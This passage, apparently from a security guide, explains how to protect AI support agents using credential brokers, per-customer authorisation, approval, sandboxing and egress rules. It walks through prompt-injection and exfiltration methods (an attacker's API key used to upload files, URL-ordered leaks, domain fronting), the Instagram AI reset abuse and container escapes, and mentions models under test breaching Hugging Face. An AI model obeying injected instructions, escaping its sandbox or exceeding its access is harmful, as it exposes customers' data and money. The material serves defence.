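To refund the mug, the shop's agent would send a signed request that names the agent, the payment service, the operation and how long it needs access. It would also give a reason, which the deciding component must ignore because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. The decision depends on the agent's identity, the shop's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. The deciding component approves routine requests automatically and sends riskier ones to a person. It signs each approval, stating the exact permission and duration, and the delivery component acts only on signed approvals.

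An intruder who takes over the deciding component finds no credentials to steal, but could sign approvals and, with a hijacked agent submitting the requests, obtain one short-lived token after another. The delivery component has to handle the real credentials, so the split doesn't protect them if an intruder takes over that component. Hartman rates this second threat as critical.

The draft offers three ways to give an agent access:

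- **Model A, proxy gateway:** The broker attaches the credential to each request, as in the mug example. The agent never holds it.
- **Model B, token minting:** The broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived, narrow token and gives that to the agent, which calls the service directly.
- **Model C, wrapping:** The broker gives the agent the real long-lived credential and schedules its revocation. Hartman recommends this only for old systems that allow nothing better.

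Hartman prefers Model B where the service supports it. A proxy adds a network hop to every request, can become a bottleneck and stops all access if it fails. The draft uses a standard called DPoP to bind each token to a temporary cryptographic key. The agent signs every request with that key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that Hartman's order should be reversed, with most companies starting with Model A. Posta writes for agentgateway, whose commercial version implements that model, but the argument is strong. DPoP protects a token only if the service checks the signature on every request, and most business software doesn't. Without that check, the agent in Model B holds a token that anyone can use until it expires.

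The shop would probably need Model A in any case, because its order system accepts only a static key. Gmail issues short-lived tokens, so Model B would work there, but the agent would hold a token for the whole mailbox. If an injected email persuaded the agent to send that token away, the thief could read the shop's mail for up to an hour. The delay from Model A's extra hop is a small drawback by comparison when the agent makes only a few requests per customer. The delay matters more for agents that make hundreds of calls in quick succession, which is why Infisical recommends placing the broker close to the agent.

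### Is theft impossible?

Microsoft says its design makes credential theft "structurally impossible". Pluto Security uses similar language about Anthropic's vaults, but limits the claim to theft through prompt injection. That narrower claim is sound, because an agent can't reveal a secret that never enters its environment. Pluto also tried to bypass the proxy by removing its settings and connecting directly to outside addresses, but every attempt failed.

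The broker still holds the secret, though, along with the secrets of every other agent that uses it. Posta acknowledges that a proxy's token store is a high-value target. In March 2026, for example, attackers stole credentials through LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI services. They put malicious code into its published packages, and the code collected cloud credentials, passwords and AI keys from machines that ran the compromised versions. Hartman reports that the wider campaign stole an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.

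Hartman presents the incident as a reason to use a broker, but it also shows a risk of using one. Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM among the proxies that can add credentials to an agent's requests. If a company had used a compromised version for that purpose, the malicious code would have run in the one place with access to all its keys.

Even so, a broker is easier to defend than an agent. It follows fixed rules, so instructions in an email have no effect on it, and attackers need a conventional software flaw or a stolen login. Hartman suggests running the delivery component without shell access, restricting its network connections and erasing each credential from memory after use. Infisical recommends putting the broker on a separate machine, because two containers on one machine share a kernel, and a kernel flaw could expose the broker. Envelope encryption can help too, if a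 second component must approve each decryption.

A secret can also reach the agent in a response. Some services require a program to exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. Anthropic's proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret in the outgoing request, but the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. OpenShell doesn't alter the content of responses either.

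A hijacked agent might even get the broker to reveal the real key. For example, the agent could write the placeholder into the notes field of an order. If the broker replaces placeholders in the body of a request, the order system saves the real key as a note, and the agent can read it by looking up the order. Checking the destination doesn't prevent this, because both requests go to the order system, where the key is meant to be used. Anthropic recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, but its platform also replaces them in the body by default. OpenShell replaces them in the body only if the developer opts in. However, it also replaces them in web addresses, so a service that repeats a search term in its reply could expose a key in the same way.

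A broker could search each response for the key it had just inserted. That would catch an exact copy, but not an encoded copy or a newly issued token.

Brokering does not protect secrets that customers send, such as the tokens in Cloudflare's support cases, because their messages become part of the agent's prompt. The platform can remove these secrets before the harness builds the prompt. This works best for API keys with a recognisable format, since a password in a sentence may look like any other word.

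Hiding a company's keys also doesn't stop an agent from using an attacker's. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how a malicious file could give its desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, the attacker's API key along with hidden instructions. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now has a proxy that rejects requests to its service unless they carry the session's own token. A credential broker can likewise refuse any request carrying a credential the platform didn't issue.

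Finally, an agent can misuse a credential it never sees. Red Hat describes an agent at an unnamed company that charged $4,000 to the wrong customer's account. The credentials were valid, but the model had chosen a plausible, incorrect account number. A placeholder would not have prevented the mistake. Similarly, if the shop's policy allows refunds, a hijacked agent can request one in the normal way, and the broker will attach the real key.

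## Why can an agent do harm with a well-protected credential?

A credential broker can check which agent is calling and which service the agent is trying to use. It usually has no information about which customer the agent is serving, or whether that customer has a right to what the agent requests.

Suppose someone finds a discarded parcel label with order number 48213. They email the shop, claim that the mug in that order arrived broken, and ask for 18 dollars in store credit, sent to their own address. The agent looks up the order, finds an 18-dollar mug and requests the credit. The broker attaches the real key, and the order system accepts the request. No credential leaked, and the email contained a false claim rather than a prompt injection.

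The agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let each user name a file for debugging output. It also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave its name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using.

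According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that it has permission to access but the user doesn't. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, which the agent can look up and the employee can't. In the shop, the agent is allowed to credit any order, but the person with the parcel label isn't allowed to credit any.

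Protecting a credential mostly supports authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that request is allowed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms should check authorisation at each tool call, because an agent with a valid token may still not be allowed to do what it is attempting.

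### The Instagram account thefts

In 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool without stealing any of the tool's credentials. Instagram's owner, Meta (2026), had announced in March that its AI support assistant could reset Facebook passwords and would later be able to reset Instagram passwords. The assistant had also begun to help some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in to either service. They can't prove ownership with a password, so Meta needs other evidence, such as control of the email address on file.

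Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault in High Touch Support, a tool that let locked-out users request a password reset link by email. The system should have rejected any request where the email address supplied differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the supplied address anyway.

The attack took little effort. In the hackers' own video, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes, the hacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The hacker then asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the hacker used the code to reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes one such request, which contains little more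 than the target's username, the hacker's email address and a thank-you.

The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Hackers apparently knew of the flaw before April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had discussed it since March. The affected accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Some hackers posted political messages, and others wanted short usernames they could resell.

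Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. It counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of them may have been recovering their own accounts, so the figure is an upper bound. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cited internal Meta documents that put the total at roughly 34,000 affected accounts. According to those documents, hackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

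Two-factor authentication may explain much of the gap between the two totals. It requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Engadget reports that hackers could request resets for accounts with this protection but could not take them over. The second factor helped because it didn't depend on the email check that had failed.

On the day it discovered the abuse, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from use and cancelled every outstanding reset link the tool had issued. It also required owners of affected accounts to authenticate again before the accounts could be used. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that users were still losing access two days later, and that hackers claimed the method still worked. That doesn't prove the flaw was still open, since some owners may have been late to notice an earlier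 theft. Meta kept its other AI support products running. The internal documents Isaac and Tan saw record a decision to pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Many reporters said that hackers had fooled Meta's chatbot. Krebs on Security wrote that the instructions on Telegram showed how to "trick" it. The article also quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, who compared such bots to human support staff whom a caller can talk into giving up an account. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* cites experts who told Reuters that hackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without independently verifying anyone's identity.

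Meta disagreed. It wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Meta's explanation fits the published evidence better, although the company has a commercial reason to defend the agent, because it had just begun selling a customer service agent to businesses. The message that 404 Media quoted contained no hidden instructions or elaborate story. If the email check had worked, even a chatbot that complied with every request could not have sent the link to a stranger.

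But the design was risky even when it worked "as intended". The tool could start a reset for any account, and for accounts without a second factor, only one check kept a stranger from getting the reset link. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the hackers, but it would also have refused some real owners who wrote much the same thing. Under either explanation, the shop should have a program outside the model decide who may change what, and someone should test that the program refuses unauthorized requests. Meta could have found this bug by asking for a reset link to be sent to the wrong address.

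### Establishing who is writing

The shop can't rely on the sender's address, because a sender can forge it, or on an order number, which may be printed on a parcel. The one-time passcode that Intercom recommends for email could work as follows at the shop:

1. A customer writes about order 48213.
2. A program outside the model finds the email address saved with that order and sends a six-digit code there.
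3. The customer enters the code on the shop's website.
4. The program checks the code and marks the conversation as belonging to that customer.

The person with the parcel label never receives the code. But if the program sent the code to whatever address the message came from, it would repeat Instagram's mistake. The shop should also avoid sending codes from its support mailbox, because an agent with access to the whole mailbox could read them, and a hijacked agent could pass one to an attacker.

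A passcode shows only that someone controls an inbox. A thief who has taken over the customer's email account will pass, and so will a real customer who lies about a broken mug. The check also doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards. If a verified customer attaches a document containing a prompt injection, the agent may still try to refund somebody else's order.

Passcodes inconvenience customers, so a shop may want to skip them for harmless questions. Intercom's *Designing and using your APIs with Data Connectors* says that looking up a customer's invoices requires a trustworthy account number, but that a business might not mind showing anyone the status of a pizza order. It also advises businesses to let customers choose from a list of their own accounts instead of typing an account number. Once a customer is verified, the shop's agent could similarly let them choose from a list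 of their recent orders.

### Checking the request where it arrives

Verifying a customer's identity does little good if the order system doesn't check that the order belongs to that customer. Intercom warns that a customer could cancel someone else's order by knowing its number, and tells businesses that the logic to prevent this "is not handled within Intercom". The business has to build the check itself or make sure that the receiving system has one.

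Before refunding the mug, the shop's order system could check that the order belongs to the verified customer, that nobody has already refunded the item, and that the money will go back to the card used to buy it. The last check removes most of the profit from impersonation, because even a mistaken refund goes to the real buyer. The person with the parcel label asked for store credit to get around that check.

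The program that checked the passcode must send the customer's identity to the order system. If the model fills it in, a hijacked agent can enter the name of the order's real owner, and the request will look legitimate. A mistake by the model could have the same effect. If the model can't change the identity, the order system could also catch errors such as the $4,000 charge to the wrong account that Red Hat described.

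Common tools for building agents leave these checks to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of the frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none of them checks by default whether the particular amount or recipient is permissible before a tool runs. Stripe's servers may add checks that the public code doesn't show.

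Mellafe Zuvic then built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It rejects tools that aren't in its policy, restricted values that aren't on an approved list, and payments above a ceiling. For operations that must not happen twice, it also requires a unique key that identifies the request. If a check fails or causes an error, ScopeGate blocks the call.

In one test, a simulated hijacked agent asked to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, while ScopeGate blocked it. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 requests in a fixed set of attacks, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that could read the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. ScopeGate's own developer ran these tests, which were small and used simulated payments, but they show that a simple rule can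 stop a bad request whatever persuaded the model to make it.

The rule still has to be correct. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN", the special value for "not a number". Software treats every greater-than comparison with NaN as false, so the amount never counted as above the ceiling. Meta's missing email check was a similar failure, in ordinary code that nobody had tested with the right input.

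A gate like this suits a shop that uses a commercial order system and can't change how that system handles requests. A fixed list works well for payout accounts, which rarely change, but which refunds are allowed depends on the customer. The platform would have to build a new list for each verified customer from their order history, without letting the model add to it.

Such checks matter more if the platform uses cheap models. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cost-optimised models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. The attacks presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task. Some flagship models also had high rates, so price alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model will resist these attacks.

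### Tokens for one customer

The shop could give the agent a token that works only for the current customer's records, instead of comparing names after the agent makes a request. A request for anyone else's order would then fail, even if the model had confused two order numbers. Intercom's user tokens work this way for customers who write through a business's website or app. For email, the platform could obtain a similar token once the customer enters the passcode.

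Hardy's remedy for the compiler follows the same principle. He replaced file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to send output there.

The shop's order database accepts a single static key, so it can't issue tokens for individual customers. If its web addresses include the customer's number, a broker could similarly limit access to one customer by rejecting requests for any other number.

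An agent can leak data even when its token grants few permissions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) studied tokens whose permissions can only shrink as one agent passes them to another. It proves that these tokens can stop an agent from gaining extra authority or sending data to an unapproved destination, but that they can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an outsider can read if the system ignores what the agent sends and how much. A support agent's replies to customers go to such a destination. A monitor that checks only the recipient can't distinguish an apology from a copy of the shop's private notes, so it has to allow both or block both.

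If the agent's token for the order system covers only one customer, only that customer's order records are at risk. But if the agent also holds a token for the whole mailbox, it could quote someone else's email in its reply. A platform can avoid this by passing the agent only the current email thread.

### Read-only access and spending limits

An agent that can only read orders can't issue a false refund. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. The shop's agent could look up the mug and draft a refund for a staff member to issue. But the shop would save much less labour than it hoped, and the agent could still tell the wrong person where a customer lives. Intercom lets businesses choose which fields Fin can see, so the shop could also hide home addresses and phone numbers from it.

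If the agent can issue refunds, limits reduce the loss even when nobody recognises an attack. Intercom recommends that the receiving system cap refunds per day. If a hijacked agent refunded 5,000 dollars an hour, the shop would lose 120,000 dollars a day. A daily cap of 500 dollars would limit the loss to 22,000 dollars over 44 days, the time between the start of the Instagram breach and its discovery.

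An agent can easily get around a limit on single requests by accident, for example by splitting an 80-dollar refund in two, so the order system should add up all refunds on an order. Surapani and colleagues identify controls on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent security.

Intercom warns that Fin may submit the same refund more than once, and advises businesses to make their systems idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The shop could identify each refund by its order and item numbers, so that a second request to refund the mug would return the first result instead of paying out another 18 dollars. If the model made up a new identifier for each attempt, the order system would treat them as separate refunds.

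A cap also lets attackers use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting, so the shop would need staff to handle refunds once the cap is reached. For changes without a dollar value, such as a new email address on an account, the shop could limit how many are made per day.

### What human approval can add

A person who reviews every action could, in principle, catch whatever the programs miss. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But within weeks Anthropic also noticed that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

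Anthropic responded partly by having the agent ask for permission less often. A sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits reduced permission requests by 84%. The company also built a mode that approves safer actions automatically, but it misses about 17% of the cases in which the agent oversteps its task.

Support staff may do better than programmers at this because a refund is easier to understand than a long command, but they would see far more near-identical requests. If one in five of the shop's messages led to a refund, staff would have 480 to approve each day. If five of those were fraudulent, an employee who approved every request without reading it would still be right about 99% of the time, and so would have little reason to read them.

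The quality of the review also depends on what the employee sees. The approval screen should show the owner of the order, the result of the identity check, the destination of the money and any earlier refunds, taken directly from the shop's systems and not from the agent's summary. At Instagram, a reviewer who saw only a polite request for a reset link would probably have approved it, but seeing the requested address beside the address on file would have given them a good reason to stop.

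Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and difficult to judge by a fixed rule. At the shop, these would include changing the email address on a customer's account, refunding money to a different card, exceeding the refund limit and deleting an account. So would emailing many customers at once, because nobody can recall the messages. An 18-dollar refund to the original card doesn't need approval if the order system has checked who is asking and who ordered the mug.

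## How well is each agent walled off, and what still gets out?

The order system can check each refund the agent requests, but it isn't involved when the agent writes and runs its own code. If a customer's spreadsheet contains a prompt injection, the program the agent writes to total it might also search the machine for other files and send them to an outside server. Isolation limits which files and servers such a program can reach.

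A platform has to isolate tenants from each other, sessions (single runs of the agent, such as one email conversation) from each other, and the agent's code from the machine that runs it (the host). A code sandbox mainly protects the host. An agent that can only call fixed tools, such as an order lookup and a refund, runs no code of its own and may not need a sandbox. Its tenants must still be isolated, because the same servers and databases may handle mail for thousands of shops.

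### Tenants and sessions

The cheapest arrangement keeps every shop's records in one database and labels each record with the shop it belongs to. Every query has to name the shop, and if a programmer forgets this in one query, a shop's agent can see another shop's customer records. Some databases can apply the restriction themselves, so that a query that doesn't name the shop returns nothing. Either way, the platform's program should supply the shop's identity, for the same reason that the model shouldn't supply the customer's identity.

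Microsoft shares much less in its Azure SRE Agent. Each agent gets its own virtual machines, file storage, network proxy and identity, and each customer gets a separate database. The product is for companies that run cloud systems. A platform serving five-person shops would probably find this too expensive and share one database among its customers.

Even within one shop, sessions need to be kept separate. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, every session on its hosted agent platform, Claude Managed Agents, gets a fresh container, and two sessions never share files, even if they use the same configuration. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, developers can start fresh or reuse an environment with its files. Reuse suits a programmer who returns to the same project each day, but at a support desk it could let one customer's session read a spreadsheet left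 over from the previous customer's.

The *Agent Platform Security Checklist*, a guide for platform builders, recommends giving each session its own environment and destroying it when the session ends. It adds that when several agents share an environment, nobody can tell afterwards which agent did what.

A new container doesn't help much if one session handles too many customers' emails. If the harness kept one session open all day for the whole mailbox, the prompt would contain every customer's email, and an injection that arrived at nine in the morning would still be there at five. Using one session per conversation avoids both problems.

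### How a container works

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the operating system's kernel through a system call, and the kernel decides whether to allow it. Containers use several features of the Linux kernel to restrict a group of processes.

Namespaces give the group its own view of the files, processes and network. A program in the shop's container can't see processes in another shop's container, so it can't stop them. Resource limits cap what the group can consume. The example in Anthropic's deployment guide allows two gigabytes of memory, two processors and 100 processes, so a runaway program can't exhaust the machine. A system-call filter rejects requests that an ordinary program has no reason to make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, and a platform can block more.

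Anthropic's example also removes administrator privileges, makes the container's own files read-only and cuts off the network. The code can write only to temporary storage, which disappears when the container stops. It can reach the outside only through a local channel to a proxy on the host.

The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions, and every container on the machine shares that kernel. An attacker who can run code in a container and knows of a suitable kernel flaw can therefore bypass all the restrictions at once.

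### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This kernel is an ordinary program. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and in most cases handles it without involving the host's kernel. An attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

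Using gVisor to isolate agents changes which settings matter. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and let one run as root, the Linux administrator account. They explain that root inside gVisor does not have administrator power on the host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found a similar arrangement on Anthropic's platform, where the agent runs as root and no system-call filter is reported. An auditor using a checklist for ordinary containers would mark both settings as faults, but Pluto concluded that they were deliberate because gVisor is the boundary.

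The extra kernel slows some work down. According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at about normal speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Totalling a spreadsheet is mostly calculation, but loading the library that reads it may involve opening many small files.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. If an attacker takes over that kernel, the hypervisor still protects the host. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and imitates devices such as disks for them. A microVM leaves out most of those imitated devices, so attackers have fewer of them to exploit. Firecracker is the best-known example. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines, so operators can keep using their usual container tools.

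According to Anthropic, Firecracker starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, with a memory overhead of under 5 MiB per microVM. A hundred microVMs would add less than 500 MiB, not counting the memory that each one's kernel and programs use. A customer who waits several seconds for a model's reply won't notice an extra eighth of a second.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
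| What an attacker has to break | The host's kernel, or the software that starts containers | gVisor's kernel, then the host's defences | The hypervisor, usually after taking over the kernel inside |
| Isolation, as Anthropic rates it | Depends on the setup | Excellent if set up correctly | Excellent if set up correctly |
| Overhead, as Anthropic rates it | Low | Medium to high | High |

Anthropic's "high" rating applies to virtual machines in general, including heavier ones than Firecracker. A support platform starts a sandbox only for the occasional spreadsheet, so the overhead of the stronger options looks acceptable.

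### Recent escapes

Attackers can also target runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws that let a container with specially chosen mount settings break out. Updating runc fixes them. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, June 2026) announced a low-severity flaw that lets a malicious container image make limited changes to the host's files. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fix it. To exploit any of the four flaws, an attacker needs some control over how the container is built or started. Someone who emails a support agent wouldn't normally have that control, provided the platform supplies its own images and settings.

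A kernel flaw that became public in September 2026 required much less. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, reports that an unprivileged program in a standard container could use it to become root on the host. A hijacked agent that can run code could run such a program. Linux developers fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu still listed its main kernel package as vulnerable on 23 September, a day after a security firm published working attack code. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks. gVisor would probably have prevented the program from reaching the faulty code, because it has its own version of the local sockets involved.

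PwnEscape is a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and it lets a virtual machine read its host's memory. Firecracker also uses KVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw could be exploited in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests. Cimpanu (2026), in *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability*, reported the fix on 19 October.

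Reading the host's memory is serious in itself because the memory may contain other tenants' data. This is one more reason to keep the credential broker on a separate machine. A platform can also install kernel fixes within days and give tenants with especially sensitive data their own hosts.

A support platform is still more likely to lose data through its own mistakes, even if PwnEscape is a reason to trust hypervisors a little less. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy its own engineers had built. Attackers also need rare skill to escape from a virtual machine, but only a persuasive email to try exploiting a badly chosen network rule.

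### What belongs outside the sandbox

The harness and the log belong outside the sandbox, as the credentials do. If the log were inside, a malicious program could delete the record of what it had done. Pluto Security concluded that, on Anthropic's platform, code that takes over the sandbox can't alter the log or influence the harness. But anyone with the developer's API key can delete a session along with its log.

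The separation also helps when a container dies. Anthropic's harness treats the failure as a tool error and passes it to the model, which can request a new container. Sessions that don't need a container can also start without waiting for one. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. Since few support emails require running code, a support desk would get most of this benefit.

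The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. One advantage of the old design was that no outside program could grant an exception to the isolation. In Claude Code, an outer program decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get it to run a command unsandboxed. A support platform can have the reliability of the newer Cowork design and still prevent such exceptions if its harness has no option to run code outside the sandbox.

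Work that happens before the sandbox starts is easy to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings file at start-up and ran a command in it. A support platform might make a similar mistake by converting attachments to text on its main server. The conversion software processes files from strangers, so it should also run in a sandbox.

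The refund tool is outside the sandbox by design. Pluto Security warns that when a developer adds a custom tool to Anthropic's platform, the tool runs in the developer's own application, where the sandbox and its network rules don't apply. Even the strongest microVM can't stop a false refund, so the order system's checks have to catch it.

Package stores, proxies and other services around a sandbox often serve many sandboxes at once. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which is evidence that such shared services need as much protection as the sandbox itself.

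### Controlling what leaves

Egress controls are rules about which outside destinations an environment may contact, and how. They matter most when every other defence against prompt injection has failed, because a hijacked agent that has read private data still needs a way to send it out.

In a typical design, the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. To reach an outside service, a program sends its request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist of permitted hosts and forwards or rejects the request.

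In April 2026, Pluto Security tried to bypass Anthropic's proxy but failed because the container had no service for turning host names into addresses, and a firewall dropped direct connections. The testers also tried to reach the cloud provider's internal metadata address, where a cloud machine can often get its own credentials. The request left the container but got no answer. When they copied one container's proxy token into another, the proxy rejected it.

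Pluto found a smaller weakness. Any program in the sandbox could read the token, which contained the full allowlist, so a hijacked agent could learn which routes were open without trying each one.

Encryption can hide a request's real destination from the proxy. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's open-source sandbox checks only the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code could get around this check with domain fronting, where the program names a permitted host when it opens the connection, then names a different host inside the encrypted request. This can work when the same content delivery network serves both hosts. To stop it, the proxy has to decrypt the request and compare the two names.

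A proxy that decrypts traffic can also search it for private data. The *Agent Platform Security Checklist* recommends this for high-security environments, because a host allowlist can't stop data from leaving in a request to a permitted host. The search would catch a card number in plain text, but would probably miss one that a program had encoded first.

The simplest and best rule for the shop is to block all internet access from the sandbox, since code that totals a spreadsheet doesn't need it. Anthropic's platform has a setting that allows no hosts but keeps the session's attached files available. The order lookup still works if it is a tool outside the sandbox.

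### A correct destination and the wrong account

The theft of files through Claude Cowork shows that an allowlist can work as designed and still fail. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Cowork can't function without Anthropic's API, so the allowlist had to include it. The agent uploaded the files to that API using an attacker's key, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list. The API then used the key to decide which account should receive the files, so they went to the attacker's.

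The engineers now suggest treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function the host offers. They had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The entry that the developers meant to let Cowork call the model also let it upload files to any account.

Anthropic afterwards added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token and has to decrypt each request to the API. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something for the agent, which would have been another way around the allowlist.

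The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by any other customer's program. It is clear only at the machine that a request came from a particular session and should carry that session's token. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. A hosted platform can put its proxy outside the sandbox and still identify which session each request came from.

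The same weakness exists on any permitted host where an outsider can open an account. The shop's own order system is fairly safe to allow because an attacker has no account there to receive stolen files, but a file-sharing service or code-hosting site is much riskier.

Anthropic's platform has a setting that lets a sandbox install software packages by opening access to a list of public hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. According to *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, one user's public notes on the platform, the setting controls access by host, not by operation, so a sandbox that can download from GitHub can also upload to it. A hijacked agent with an attacker's GitHub token could send files out that way. The shop can leave this setting off, because the notes list common spreadsheet libraries among the software already installed.

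An agent may also be able to reach hosts that the customer didn't allow. In its April test, Pluto Security allowed a single host and found six more in the token, all added by Anthropic, including the error-reporting service Sentry and one of Anthropic's own test servers. Pluto accepts that the platform needs some of these connections, but they didn't appear in the configuration customers could see. Anyone can open a Sentry account, so in principle someone could have sent data out through Sentry, as happened with Anthropic's API.

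### Does the open default still apply?

Pluto's testers also found that a developer who followed the quickstart guide got unrestricted network access and every built-in tool, with no requests for approval. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* described unrestricted network access as the default. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* listed the same default in June 2026 but recommended an allowlist for production use.

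By late November, Anthropic had revised the guide to recommend limited access unless the agent has to reach sites that nobody can list in advance. The guide no longer describes unrestricted access as the default. Anthropic also warns that "model behavior is not a security control" and that code in an unrestricted sandbox can send out anything the sandbox contains.

The default seems to have changed only in part. According to the user's notes as of 4 December, the form on Anthropic's website starts with limited network access, but a developer who creates an environment through the API and leaves the setting out still gets unrestricted access. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list no change to the API default between July and November. A support platform would create environments through the API and could leave the network open by omitting the setting, so it should specify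 the setting every time.

Anthropic did close a related gap on 7 October by extending the sandbox's allowlist to its platform's web tools, which run on Anthropic's servers and not in the sandbox. Before that, a shop could block every host and the agent could still fetch web pages.

Fetching a page can leak data because the address can carry it. A hijacked agent could add a customer's phone number to the end of an attacker's web address, and the attacker would find the number in the server's records. Since October, the fetch tool has opened only addresses that have appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. It won't open an address that the model has made up, so the agent can't send the phone number this way.

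This rule is weaker if the harness puts customers' emails in the user's message, because every web address in a stranger's email then qualifies. An attacker could list ten addresses, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and tell the agent to open them in the order those digits appear in the phone number. A strict allowlist would stop this, since none of the ten would be on it.

### Email as a way out

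A support agent has to send messages to strangers. The platform usually sends them through a mail tool outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network rules don't apply to them. Gmail's permissions don't limit the recipients either, because a token that allows sending allows it to any address. The platform therefore has to build the restrictions into the mail tool.

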